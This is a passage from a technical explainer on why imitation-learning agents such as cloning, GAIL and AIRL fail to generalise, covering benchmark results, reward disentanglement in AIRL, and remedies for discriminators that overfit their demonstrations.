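In FixColour, the agents drove a similar forward arc wherever they started. In MoveToCorner and FindDupe, they sometimes drove past the side of a block that had moved slightly. When an object had an unfamiliar colour, some agents froze and others set off in the wrong direction.

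The arc is a clear case of memorisation. Toyer and colleagues designed the jitter test partly to catch memorised action sequences, but it hardly detected this one, and GAIL still scored 0.84 on FixColour under jitter. Pushing one block out of a rectangle leaves some room for error, so repeating the same arc can presumably succeed when everything has moved by only a few per cent.

Cloning handled new colours better than GAIL, although cloning was worse in the demonstration setting. GAIL's discriminator may have learned to recognise features, such as an exact colour, that identify the demonstrations but are irrelevant to the task. As in Labyrinth, practice could not correct this because the agent never practised in the altered settings.

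### Four attempted remedies

The agents in the table above already used two remedies, image augmentation and an agent-centred view. Toyer and colleagues measured the effect of these by removing them, and they also tried a gradient penalty and multi-task training:

| Change to the standard method | Demonstration setting | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC without augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
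| BC with a fixed overhead view | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| BC trained on all tasks | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL without augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GAIL with a fixed overhead view | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| GAIL with a gradient penalty (WGAIL-GP) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| GAIL trained on all tasks | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

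**Augmentation** means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Here the copies were shifted by up to 5%, rotated by up to 5 degrees, and given some noise and a slight change of colour. For cloning, this raised the jitter score from 0.37 to 0.56 but the layout score only from 0.12 to 0.14. Nearly all the benefit came from the shifts and rotations. The colour changes did little, probably because they were too small. They moved each hue by at most about 9 degrees around the colour circle, far less than it takes to turn red into green. GAIL needed augmentation even to learn the harder tasks in the demonstration setting.

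**An agent-centred view** keeps the robot at the same place in the image, facing the same way. In MoveToRegion, agents with this view tended to turn until the rectangle was in the centre of the image and then drive forward, which works for a rectangle almost anywhere. On new layouts of this task, GAIL scored 0.71 with the agent-centred view and 0.08 with a fixed overhead view. On new colours, it scored 0.40 with the agent-centred view and 0.95 with the overhead view. The overhead-view agent may have done well on new colours because it paid too little attention to the rectangle. If it steered by its own position in the workspace, a new colour would do no harm, but it would fail once the rectangle moved.

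WGAIL-GP changes how GAIL measures the distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, and penalises the discriminator if its output changes too sharply with small changes in the image. It did worse than ordinary GAIL in every setting, including the demonstration setting, because it had learned the tasks less well.

**Multi-task training** shares all but the last layer of the network across the eight tasks. It was meant to make the agent depend less on any particular colour or object by showing it more of them. Cloning improved on FixColour in the demonstration setting, but its colour score on FindDupe fell from 0.60 to 0.31. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the policy may have used colour to work out which task it was doing. They kept the batch size and the length of training unchanged, so each task also got only about an eighth of the training examples. The result is therefore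 weak evidence against multi-task training in general.

### Why ignoring a change is not enough

Augmentation adds an altered image to the training data and labels it with the expert's original action. If the expert turned left in the original image, the policy learns to turn left in the shifted copy. The label is still correct after a tiny shift, or after a colour change when colour is irrelevant. But if the rectangle moves to the robot's other side, the correct action is to turn right, which copies labelled "left" cannot teach. Adding much larger shifts with the same label would make the policy worse, because it would learn to turn left wherever the rectangle was.

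Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, found a case of such harm. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, the finger's angle determines the best action. Cloning scored 940 without augmentation and 730 with it. The researchers suspect that the rotated images made it harder for the policy to determine that angle.

The agent-centred view instead helps by making many layouts look alike at the moments that matter, so the same simple behaviour is correct in all of them. This is enough to drive to a single rectangle, but not to choose among several blocks and plan a way around them.

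### Was the expert's intent clear?

One could object that the test is unfair, because a single scene leaves the goal as ambiguous as Labyrinth's fixed corner did. An agent that learned "drive into the blue rectangle", and freezes when there is no blue rectangle, has still learned a goal that fits its demonstrations.

To limit ambiguity, Toyer and colleagues chose demonstrations from which a human observer could infer the goal well enough to succeed in the test settings, and they left out tests where the goal would still be unclear. MoveToCorner has no layout test, for example, because its demonstrations fit both "push the block to the top left" and "push it to the opposite corner". They also cite evidence that 14-month-old infants can imitate actions they have seen even when the objects have a different colour or shape, or the room looks different.

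This answer makes the benchmark a reasonable target, but it doesn't show that the information is in the demonstrations. A human observer already knows that people rarely care about the exact curve a robot drives. A network that starts from random weights has only the ten recordings, and nothing in them favours the intended rule. Toyer and colleagues accept much of this, since they expect success to require further information about the demonstrator's goal.

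### Pretraining on the same suite

That information might come from pretraining, in which a network learns general features of images before it learns to imitate. Chen, Toyer and colleagues tested five kinds of pretraining on three MAGICAL tasks, using the demonstrations and 150,000 steps of random movement in the demonstration setting.

For cloning, pretraining largely solved the colour problem in MoveToRegion, raising the score with new colours from 0.54 to between 0.97 and 1.00. But the layout score fell from 0.64 to about 0.5 or less. As with the overhead view, the policy coped better with new colours but worse with new layouts, perhaps because it relied less on seeing the goal. In MatchRegions, where the robot has to push all blocks of the right colour into a rectangle, the layout score stayed at about 0.04 with every kind of pretraining. GAIL gained little, as its colour score in MoveToRegion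 was 0.67 without pretraining and between 0.65 and 0.69 with it. Across all their benchmarks, Chen, Toyer and colleagues found that pretraining added little to well-tuned augmentation.

### The same pattern in large robot models

Pretraining has since grown enormously, and vision-language-action models now learn from large collections of images, text and robot recordings. They take a camera image and a written instruction as input, and researchers usually adapt them to a task by cloning. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) altered a popular set of simulated robot-arm tasks much as MAGICAL alters its scenes. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time in the standard test mostly failed when objects were in new positions. Some still reached for an object that had been removed. The best of the three models, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with changed positions,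 while the other two scored zero.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that leave the required action the same, such as new wording, from changes that demand a different one. Both models tested did worse on the second kind in every group of tasks. In 381 targeted trials, 69% of π0.5's runs followed a familiar behaviour, and only 4% had no coherent trajectory. The model could follow a target that moved by 10 cm, so it was using vision to guide the movement rather than blindly replaying coordinates. But when two objects changed places, it often went for the wrong one because that object stood in the familiar spot, even if the object had also shifted a little.

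To fix this, they added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different action because the scene is different. In simulation, they made these by mirroring a scene, transforming the arm's path to match and keeping only the runs that succeeded. Success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot, training on the same number of demonstrations but from different layouts raised success in unseen positions from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts. The difference between scenes also has to be visible. In one group of tasks, mirroring scenes from front to back changed the correct action but left the image looking similar, and success in the original scenes fell from 94% to 24%.

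In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) went further and rearranged every object at random, producing about 130,000 training trajectories from the original human demonstrations. They also gave the policy an explicit list of object positions. It averaged 0.55 on tests with changed positions or tasks, while the best earlier model averaged 0.11 on the public leaderboard. That comparison overstates the gain, because π0.5 does much better on the task tests when it receives the same instructions as their policy. More convincingly, when they shuffled the listed positions but left the camera images correct, success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was acting on the listed positions. They did not vary the objects' colours or textures, and the policy scored lowest when appearance changed.

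*Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (2026) reports that giving π0.5 the target's location helped similarly, raising its success rate with changed positions from 47.0% to 72.2%.

Practising with reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem on its own. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to imitate one demonstration per task, then had it practise. Average success on five tasks rose from 39% to 89% in the original arrangement, but when two objects swapped places it was 0% before and after practice. The policies kept most of their performance when colours, textures or wording changed, which Kowshik and colleagues attribute to pretraining. Gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice helped with larger shifts and brought the policy close to one cloned from 50 demonstrations.

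That last remedy would be harder to apply to GAIL. Kowshik and colleagues rewarded the robot for completing the task, a reward that still applies when the objects are rearranged. A GAIL discriminator trained on demonstrations of one scene can give a correct solution a low score just because the objects are in different places.

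## Rewards learned by AIRL when the environment changes

AIRL is meant to avoid the problem of a discriminator misjudging correct behaviour in a rearranged scene. Its learned reward should remain valid when the environment changes, so that an agent can retrain without new demonstrations. This works in theory under strict conditions, but it has worked in only some experiments.

The reward AIRL learns may help in a changed environment, but only if a policy is retrained with it, which takes more practice in the new environment or a simulation of it. If AIRL's original policy is used there unchanged, there is little reason to expect it to generalise better than GAIL's, since both learned by matching the expert in the old environment.

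### What AIRL's discriminator keeps

GAIL's discriminator ideally ends up at 0.5 everywhere, so Fu and colleagues gave AIRL's a fixed formula with a learned function f inside it:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

Here s′ is the state after the action. The current policy supplies π(a|s), so training only has to find f. When the policy imitates the expert perfectly, D is still 0.5, which requires exp f to equal π(a|s). Since the policy now matches the expert, f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. If the expert goes left from a cell 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, f is −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right, so f still ranks the actions even though the discriminator can no longer distinguish the expert from the agent.

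That ranking is not yet a reward for the task. AIRL assumes an expert that receives a small bonus for randomness, and for such an expert the logarithm equals the advantage of the action. The advantage is the total reward the expert can expect after taking the action, minus the total it can expect from the state in general (the state's value, V). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) points out that whether an action brings reward immediately or leads to a high-value state cannot be determined from the advantage alone. This distinction matters when the environment changes and the same action leads to a different state.

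### A blocked route

Suppose an agent in a small maze receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the two-step left route from the start has a return of 0.9 and the four-step right route has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, so the expert goes left.

If the reward is now the expert's advantage, stored as one number for each cell and move (leaving out the bonus for randomness), both steps of the left route score 0. The first step to the right scores 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171, and the other three steps on that route score 0. A new agent trained on these numbers in the same maze correctly goes left.

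Then someone builds a wall just to the left of the start. Moving left now leaves the agent where it is, but the stored score for that move is still 0. Pushing at the wall forever totals 0, while taking the right-hand route to the goal totals −0.171, so the best policy under this reward is to push at the wall. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled, because it scores each action by what the best policy did in the training environment.

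### Reward shaping

AIRL's remedy builds on a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell about reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning. The theorem shows that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step doesn't change the best policy, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Along any route, the number for each intermediate state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the discount factor γ makes the two cancel. The total therefore changes only by −Φ(start), which is the same for every route.

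An observer who sees only the expert's behaviour therefore cannot tell the true reward from a shaped one. The advantage is itself a shaped reward, with V as Φ. Shaping is harmless while the calculation uses the actual next cell. The trouble in the example comes from storing the result by cell and move, which builds in the old next cell. These are the discounted totals in the blocked maze:

| Reward used for retraining | Right route to the goal | Pushing at the wall forever |
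|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.729 | 0 |
| Advantage stored for each cell and move | −0.171 | 0 |
| True reward, shaped with the actual next cell | −0.171 | −0.9 |
| True reward plus 0.2 on every step | 1.417 | 2.0 |

With shaping based on the actual next cell, each push costs 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, so the right route wins again.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

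The function g is meant to be the reward worth keeping, and h absorbs the shaping. The important restriction is that g receives only the state. It has no way to store "left is good from here", whereas a version that also receives the action, g(s, a), can. In the example, g should end up paying for the goal cell and h should end up as the value of each cell. (In this notation, the agent collects the reward for a cell when it leaves, which delays payment by one step but doesn't change which route is best.)

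### The two theorems and their conditions

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under all the dynamics being considered. By their first theorem, a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics if it depends only on the state and makes the expert's policy optimal in the training environment. The theorem assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state and that the dynamics are decomposable, a condition explained below. Their second theorem is that a reward must depend only on the state if it is disentangled for all dynamics. The second theorem holds for rewards calculated from the state and action, but the third row of the table is an exception because shaping that uses the actual next state is also safe.

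For AIRL itself, they prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value plus a constant. This result also requires deterministic dynamics, where an action in a given state always has the same effect. Kang's version of the proof shows what each condition does. Let δ(s) be the error in g and Δ(s) the error in h. If f is exactly right on every possible step, then

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

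When a state has two possible successors, the first two terms are the same for both, so Δ must have the same value at both successors. Decomposability means that all states are linked in this way, directly or through a chain. Δ therefore equals a constant c at every state, and δ equals (1 − γ)c.

An ordinary grid can fail this condition. Suppose its cells are coloured like a chessboard and every move takes the agent to a neighbouring cell. The successors of any cell then all have the same colour, so no link joins white cells to black ones. A reward with a bonus on white cells and a matching penalty on black ones would explain the expert's behaviour equally well. If a later version of the maze allowed the agent to stand still, it might wait on a white cell indefinitely. In a maze like Labyrinth, where bumping into a wall leaves the agent in place, a cell next to a wall can lead to itself or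 to a neighbour, which links the colours.

Those links have to appear in the data, however. In the theory, the expert takes every possible action at least occasionally. A path-finding program that always takes the shortest route never bumps into a wall and goes from most cells to only one next cell, so its demonstrations contain almost none of these links.

Random dynamics cause a further problem. The advantage of an action is an average over everything that might happen next, but f depends on the one next state that did happen, so the two may not match. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) addresses such mismatches by using a learned model of the environment to build transition information into the shaping. Kang argues that such a repair makes the formula consistent but does not guarantee that AIRL recovers the true reward.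 For example, if every action scattered the agent across the maze with the same probabilities, all cells would be linked, but the expert's choices would have no consequences and we could learn nothing about the reward from them. The first theorem, which doesn't require deterministic dynamics, therefore needs a stronger condition than decomposability when outcomes are random.

Adding a constant to the reward makes no difference if the process never ends, but it can matter in the many tasks that stop at the goal. In the last row of the table, an extra 0.2 per step makes pushing at the wall worth 2.0 and reaching the goal only 1.417, because the agent stops collecting reward once it reaches the goal. Arnob (2020) notes in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many implementations give the state after the end of an episode a reward of zero by default, which biases learning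 in this way. Arnob's version learns a reward for that state as well.

*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) uses the state-action form because the state-only form needs the actual next state, which is often unavailable without a faithful simulator. This choice gives up the guarantee about new dynamics. Kang favours an alternative from economists who infer preferences from choices, which is to assume that the payoff of one action in each state is known. In a classic model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is known. The rewards for all other actions can then be calculated from the expert's choices and the dynamics, even if those rewards depend on the action or the dynamics are random.

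### The shifting maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the idea on small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where only actions taken from one state earned a reward. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy retrained on it was optimal under new dynamics. State-action AIRL recovered an advantage, and a policy retrained on that did only slightly better than random actions. The transition probabilities were randomly drawn, so the method probably worked here without the deterministic dynamics that the proof assumes.

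Two harder tests followed. In the shifting maze, a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The opening is on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the other test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and then two of its front legs shrink and stop working. The table gives the outcomes, with mean scores over five runs where the method's failure or success has a number attached:

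| Carried over from training | Shifting maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| State-only AIRL reward | Consistently reaches the goal | Crawls forwards (130.3) |
| State-action AIRL reward | Takes the old, blocked path | Does not move forwards |
| GAIL policy, run unchanged | Takes the old, blocked path (−29.9) | Does not move forwards (−58.8) |
| State-only GAN-GCL reward | Fails (−41.8) | Fails (−43.4) |
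| State-action GAN-GCL reward | Fails (−40.2) | Fails (−44.8) |

GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that scores whole trajectories instead of single steps. It performed poorly even in the original tasks, so its failure here is weak evidence about whether its rewards transfer.

The comparison with GAIL is uneven because the AIRL agents practised in the altered environment before the test and GAIL's policy did not. The two AIRL rows are a better comparison, because both agents retrained and only the inputs to the reward differed. The ant learned a new gait with state-only rewards, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, but made no progress with state-action rewards. In the maze, the state-action reward drew the agent towards the blocked path, much as the stored advantages did in the worked example.

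The ant trained on the learned reward scored only about 41% of the 315.5 reached by an ant trained on the true reward with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

The state-only form can also be worse at plain imitation. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action form and 1,811 for the expert. Fu and colleagues got AIRL's good results on ordinary benchmarks with the state-action form and its good transfer results with the state-only form, so they did not show both strengths in one version.

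### The learning algorithm matters

Arnob tried to get good imitation and good transfer from a single version of AIRL. Fu and colleagues had used an on-policy reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns only from recent runs of the current policy. Arnob's main change was to use soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that needs fewer new runs because it stores old ones and learns from them repeatedly. Arnob also made the reward depend only on the state and trained the policy on g directly, without the shaping term.

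The agent solved the shifting maze, although its performance varied widely between runs, but it failed to relearn in the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the specific leg sizes may have suited Fu and colleagues' method. However, SAC averaged 1,089 in the same altered body when it trained on the true reward, so the body was not too difficult for the algorithm. The failure more likely came from the learned reward, or from Arnob's choice to continue training the old policy, which by then explored very little. Starting episodes from varied positions helped in the maze, which supports the idea that exploration was part of the problem there.

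In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, using all four combinations of the two for learning the reward and then retraining with it. The five transfers were the shifting maze, two more complicated mazes, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC worked best overall and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm was used for retraining.

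This fits Arnob's result in the ant, since Arnob learned the reward with SAC. It also shows that a failed transfer doesn't prove the reward is bad. Retraining with PPO worked well in the simplest maze transfer, but in the other tests, retraining with SAC gave clearly better results from rewards learned in the same way.

The reason is less certain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the higher variance of off-policy learning, but the variance they calculate comes from reweighting old samples by a ratio of probabilities, which the SAC update Arnob describes doesn't use. The discriminator may be a better explanation. Its formula uses the current policy's action probabilities, but Arnob trained it on stored samples that included runs of older policies. Because of that mismatch, an output of 0.5 no longer means that f has recovered the expert's probabilities.

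Zhang and colleagues also argue that the environment is rarely the obstacle. They replace decomposability with a condition on the rank of a matrix and show that large random environments almost always satisfy it. But the scattering example also satisfies it, and the expert's behaviour there gives no information about the reward, so the condition cannot be sufficient. The experimental comparison doesn't depend on this condition.

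### New voyages on the same map

A test with real demonstrations gives some support to the state-only form. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from the tracks of cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. The full dataset had 3,186 voyages by 202 vessels on a grid of hexagonal cells about 7 km wide. They then froze each reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. These are the percentages of held-out voyages, by vessels absent from training, in which the new agent reached its destination:

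| Source of the frozen reward | Destination reached |
|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only g | 81% |
| GAIL's discriminator | 62% |
| AIRL, unrestricted form | 59% |
| Linear reward | 18% |
| No reward (random moves) | 9% |

GAIL's discriminator still provided a useful reward, although in theory its output should have flattened out at 0.5. Training usually stops short of that point, so some signal remains. The inputs also included the distance and direction to the destination, which make it easy for a reward to favour progress towards a new goal. The unrestricted form of AIRL omitted π from the discriminator and used the raw output as the reward, which made it similar in design to GAIL. The difference between their scores is within the variation between training runs.

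The agent trained on the linear reward reached its destination in at most 39% of voyages, then got worse with further training. It had learned to loiter in high-reward areas instead of finishing the voyage. The last row of the blocked-maze table shows the same incentive.

PEMIRL, an extension of AIRL that adds a description of each vessel, produced a policy that reached the destination in only 4% of held-out voyages, while a new agent trained on PEMIRL's frozen reward reached it in 59%. A learned reward can therefore be usable even when the policy learned with it is poor. However, the map and the effects of actions stayed the same, so the study tests new goals and vessels but not new dynamics.

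### Demonstrations under several dynamics

When the dynamics change, a reward learned in one environment can transfer worse than a copied policy. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using small artificial problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 expert trajectories and was then tested on 1,000 unseen dynamics. They did not test AIRL, and their rewards could depend on the action as well as the state. The numbers are the worst shortfall from the best possible performance, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two of the ten available training dynamics. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

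| Method | Used in the new dynamics | Uniform | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, one training dynamics | Policy unchanged | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one training dynamics | Retrained on the reward | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL, one training dynamics | Retrained on the reward | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| Robust imitation (RIME), several dynamics | Policy unchanged | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, all ten in rotation | Retrained on the reward | 3.2 | 19.6 |
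| Inverse reinforcement learning, most informative dynamics | Retrained on the reward | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the demonstrations came from one environment, retraining on a learned reward did worse than running the cloned policy. The blocked-route example gives a reason to expect this when rewards can depend on the action. GAIL did worst, even though its agents were retrained for each new environment. That retraining makes this a fairer test of GAIL's reward than Fu and colleagues' comparison.

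In the uniform sets, most of the improvement came from seeing the expert under different dynamics, which helped RIME's single policy nearly as much as it helped the learned rewards. In the mixed sets, the learned rewards had a clearer advantage, but only when the learner chose where the expert should demonstrate.

Seeing an expert behave well in two different environments rules out many rewards that would explain its behaviour in either one alone. Villin and colleagues prove that the remaining error has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments' dynamics reveal, so more demonstrations from the same environments cannot remove it.

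In another test, with 100 random mazes, the learner chose which maze the expert should demonstrate next. With 20 demonstrations, it did as well as a learner that took the mazes in rotation did with 100. The learner that chose its mazes often picked ones in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the cells it can reach are all worth the same, whereas a successful run along the shortest path doesn't show whether they are.

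## Discriminators that recognise the demonstrations instead of the task

AIRL's guarantees about transfer assume that the discriminator is trained with the true frequency of each expert action. In practice it is trained on a limited set of demonstrations, and it can learn to recognise them by anything that differs from the agent's own episodes, whether or not the difference matters for the task. The learned reward function then either rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrations in irrelevant ways or gives almost the same reward whatever the agent does, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from.

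A memorising policy does far better in its training environments than in new ones, as Labyrinth's GAIL agent did in its mazes. An agent whose discriminator recognises the demonstrations instead of the task may not learn the task even in training, so its generalisation gap can be close to zero.

### How the reward stops being useful

Suppose the expert recorded the maze on a slightly brighter screen than the one the agent practises on. As Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) explain in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, such a difference does more harm as the agent improves:

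1. Early in training, the agent wanders into dead ends. The discriminator can identify the expert by its route or by the brightness. If it uses the route, the reward is helpful.
2. As the agent's routes become more like the expert's, the route separates the two less well. Brightness still separates them perfectly, so training shifts the discriminator towards brightness.
3. Every image from the agent is dim, so D is close to 0 for all of them. With GAIL's reward of −ln(1 − D), a good move with D = 0.01 earns 0.010 and a bad one with D = 0.001 earns 0.001, compared with about 0.69 when D is 0.5. The agent cannot change the brightness, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

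With AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), the same two moves receive −4.6 and −6.9. Every step then lowers the agent's total reward, so if an episode can end early, the agent may simply learn to end it.

A discriminator can recognise the demonstrations more easily when there are few of them. The optimal discriminator outputs 0 for anything that only the learner visits. Almost every camera image is unique, so if the demonstrations stand in for the expert, the optimal output is 0 for nearly everything the learner sees. Networks usually avoid this extreme because they respond similarly to similar images, but a large network trained on few demonstrations can come close to it.

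The brightness difference in this example appears in every recording, so collecting more recordings on the same screen won't help. Other differences arise by chance because the sample is small. For example, a discriminator can memorise the particular arrangement of objects in each of a hundred robot recordings, but more recordings make that harder.

### Two extra blocks on the table

Żołna and colleagues demonstrated both problems with simulated robot arms. For each task, they recorded 100 demonstrations by people steering the arm. The discriminator saw images and sensor readings but no actions. They gave the agent one point for every step in which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode, but used these points only to evaluate it.

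In the simplest task, the arm had to lift a red cube, and GAIL learned this reasonably well. GAIL failed once the table also held a blue and a green block, which the agent could ignore. Behavioural cloning did about as well as before, so the images were still simple enough for a policy to use. The GAIL discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations.

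Two checks support this explanation. First, the agent did much better on new block positions when its training episodes started from positions copied from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer identified the expert. Second, the discriminator scored its training demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 held-out demonstrations below 0.5, which means that it classified a human expert as the agent. This second check can detect a memorising discriminator without training another policy.

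Their remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, when neither the expert nor the agent has done anything useful yet. If the discriminator can tell whose early frames are whose, it must be using something irrelevant. TRAIL therefore trains it to maximise

G(expert, agent) − c × G(early expert, early agent)

where G is the usual GAIL objective, which is higher when the classification is better. The switch c is 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. The second term makes the discriminator unlearn whatever distinguishes the early frames.

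TRAIL also restarts an episode when the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps most successful behaviour out of the agent's data, so success remains a sign of the expert. The table compares TRAIL with a version of GAIL that has the same early stopping. The scores are approximate and show the best result in the first 12 hours of training:

| Task | Method | With image augmentation | Without |
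|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift the cube | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift the cube, two extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift the cube, two extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, neither augmentation nor the early-frame constraint was enough on its own. This is probably because the constraint also relies on a limited set of recorded frames, which a network can memorise unless augmentation keeps changing them.

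GAIL with early stopping also got worse at lifting the cube, despite augmentation, when the gripper in the demonstrations was consistently a different shade from the agent's. TRAIL outperformed the human demonstrators in the same setting.

Żołna and colleagues argue that general-purpose regularisation, which makes a network simpler or smoother without regard to the task, cannot solve this problem. To give a useful reward, the discriminator has to detect the position of the red cube in the image, so it can also detect the positions of the other blocks. If an irrelevant feature is easier to detect than the relevant one, strong regularisation may even favour the irrelevant one. In their experiments, spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply each layer's output can change, still failed with the extra blocks. Their argument is a little too strong, because a tiny discriminator on top of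 a fixed, randomly initialised image network did beat cloning on this task when combined with early stopping, although TRAIL did clearly better.

The success on plain lifting is also weaker evidence about the discriminator than it seems. The researchers replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame, as a discriminator that perfectly exploited an irrelevant cue would. The agent still reached about half of TRAIL's score, because the reinforcement learning algorithm kept the demonstrations in its memory and learned from the rewards attached to them. With the extra blocks, the agent learned nothing from the same rule.

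TRAIL needs frames that contain no information about the task. Early frames worked here, but performance gradually fell as the number used rose above about 20. Some tasks may have no suitable frames.

### Limiting the information to less than one bit

A year earlier, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, had tried to keep the discriminator from becoming too accurate, whatever features it used. An encoder q turns each state s into a code z with random noise in it, and the discriminator sees only the code. Training solves

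minimise E_expert[−log D(z)] + E_agent[−log(1 − D(z))]

subject to: average of KL(q(z|s) ‖ r(z)) ≤ I_c

The first line is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, r is a fixed bell-shaped distribution, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far the code's distribution for a given state is from r. If every state produced the same distribution r, the code would contain no information about the state. The average divergence is an upper bound on the information the code carries, and I_c is the limit on that average. During training, a penalty weight β rises when the average is above I_c and falls when it is below.

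A limit under 1 bit rules out perfect classification. Half the examples come from the expert and half from the agent, so identifying the label takes exactly 1 bit of information. The discriminator learns about the label only through the code, which can't contain more information about the label than about the state. With a limit of 0.5 bits, at least 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the label remain, so the error rate is at least 11%. Software usually calculates KL with natural logarithms, and in those units a limit of 0.5 is about 0.72 bits, which lowers the minimum error to about 5%. These figures apply to classification during training but not to the reward, which uses the code without its noise.

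Keeping the discriminator somewhat uncertain stops the reward from going flat. Peng and colleagues did this with a bottleneck, which adds noise to the discriminator's internal code and limits how much information the code carries about the input. They set the limit at 0.5 and trained a simulated humanoid to copy human movements, each from a single recording. For a dance, the average joint-angle error was 1.31 radians with GAIL and 0.40 with the bottleneck. Adding noise without the limit helped less, because the network could make its code large enough to drown out the noise. When the demonstration was a video, only the version with the bottleneck learned to run.

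They also applied the bottleneck to AIRL and tested whether the learned reward transferred. In each of two mazes, an expert walked from the bottom to a fixed goal at the top. The researchers then trained a new agent on the learned reward in the maze's mirror image. The C-maze was Fu and colleagues' shifting maze, and the S-maze had two inner walls. These are the mean returns over five runs, with standard deviations:

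| Source of the reward | Mirrored S-maze | Mirrored C-maze |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 153.2 | −5.1 |
| AIRL with bottleneck and gradient penalty | 156.5 ± 5.6 | −9.2 ± 0.4 |
| AIRL with bottleneck | 74.0 ± 38.7 | −10.0 ± 2.2 |
| AIRL with noisy code, no limit | 62.3 ± 33.2 | −25.5 ± 7.2 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −0.1 ± 0.3 | −9.1 ± 0.4 |
| AIRL | −0.2 ± 0.1 | −15.3 ± 7.8 |
| GAIL with bottleneck | 20.8 ± 39.7 | −65.6 ± 18.9 |
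| GAIL | 1.0 ± 1.3 | −24.6 ± 7.2 |

In the C-maze, plain AIRL sometimes learned a reward that fitted the training maze too closely and failed in the mirror image. The bottleneck fixed this, but so did a gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator's output smooth. In the S-maze, plain AIRL was too unstable to learn a meaningful reward, so its return there is not evidence of overfitting. Most of the improvement in the S-maze comes from the noisy code, since the difference between results with and without the information limit is well within the variation between runs. Only the bottleneck and the gradient penalty together matched the expert there.

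The bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator can use, but not which information. A discriminator restricted to half a bit can still use it to encode the positions of irrelevant blocks if those best identify the expert. Smoothness was enough in the mazes, where the state is a position on a plane and contains no distracting objects.

### Levels that give the expert away

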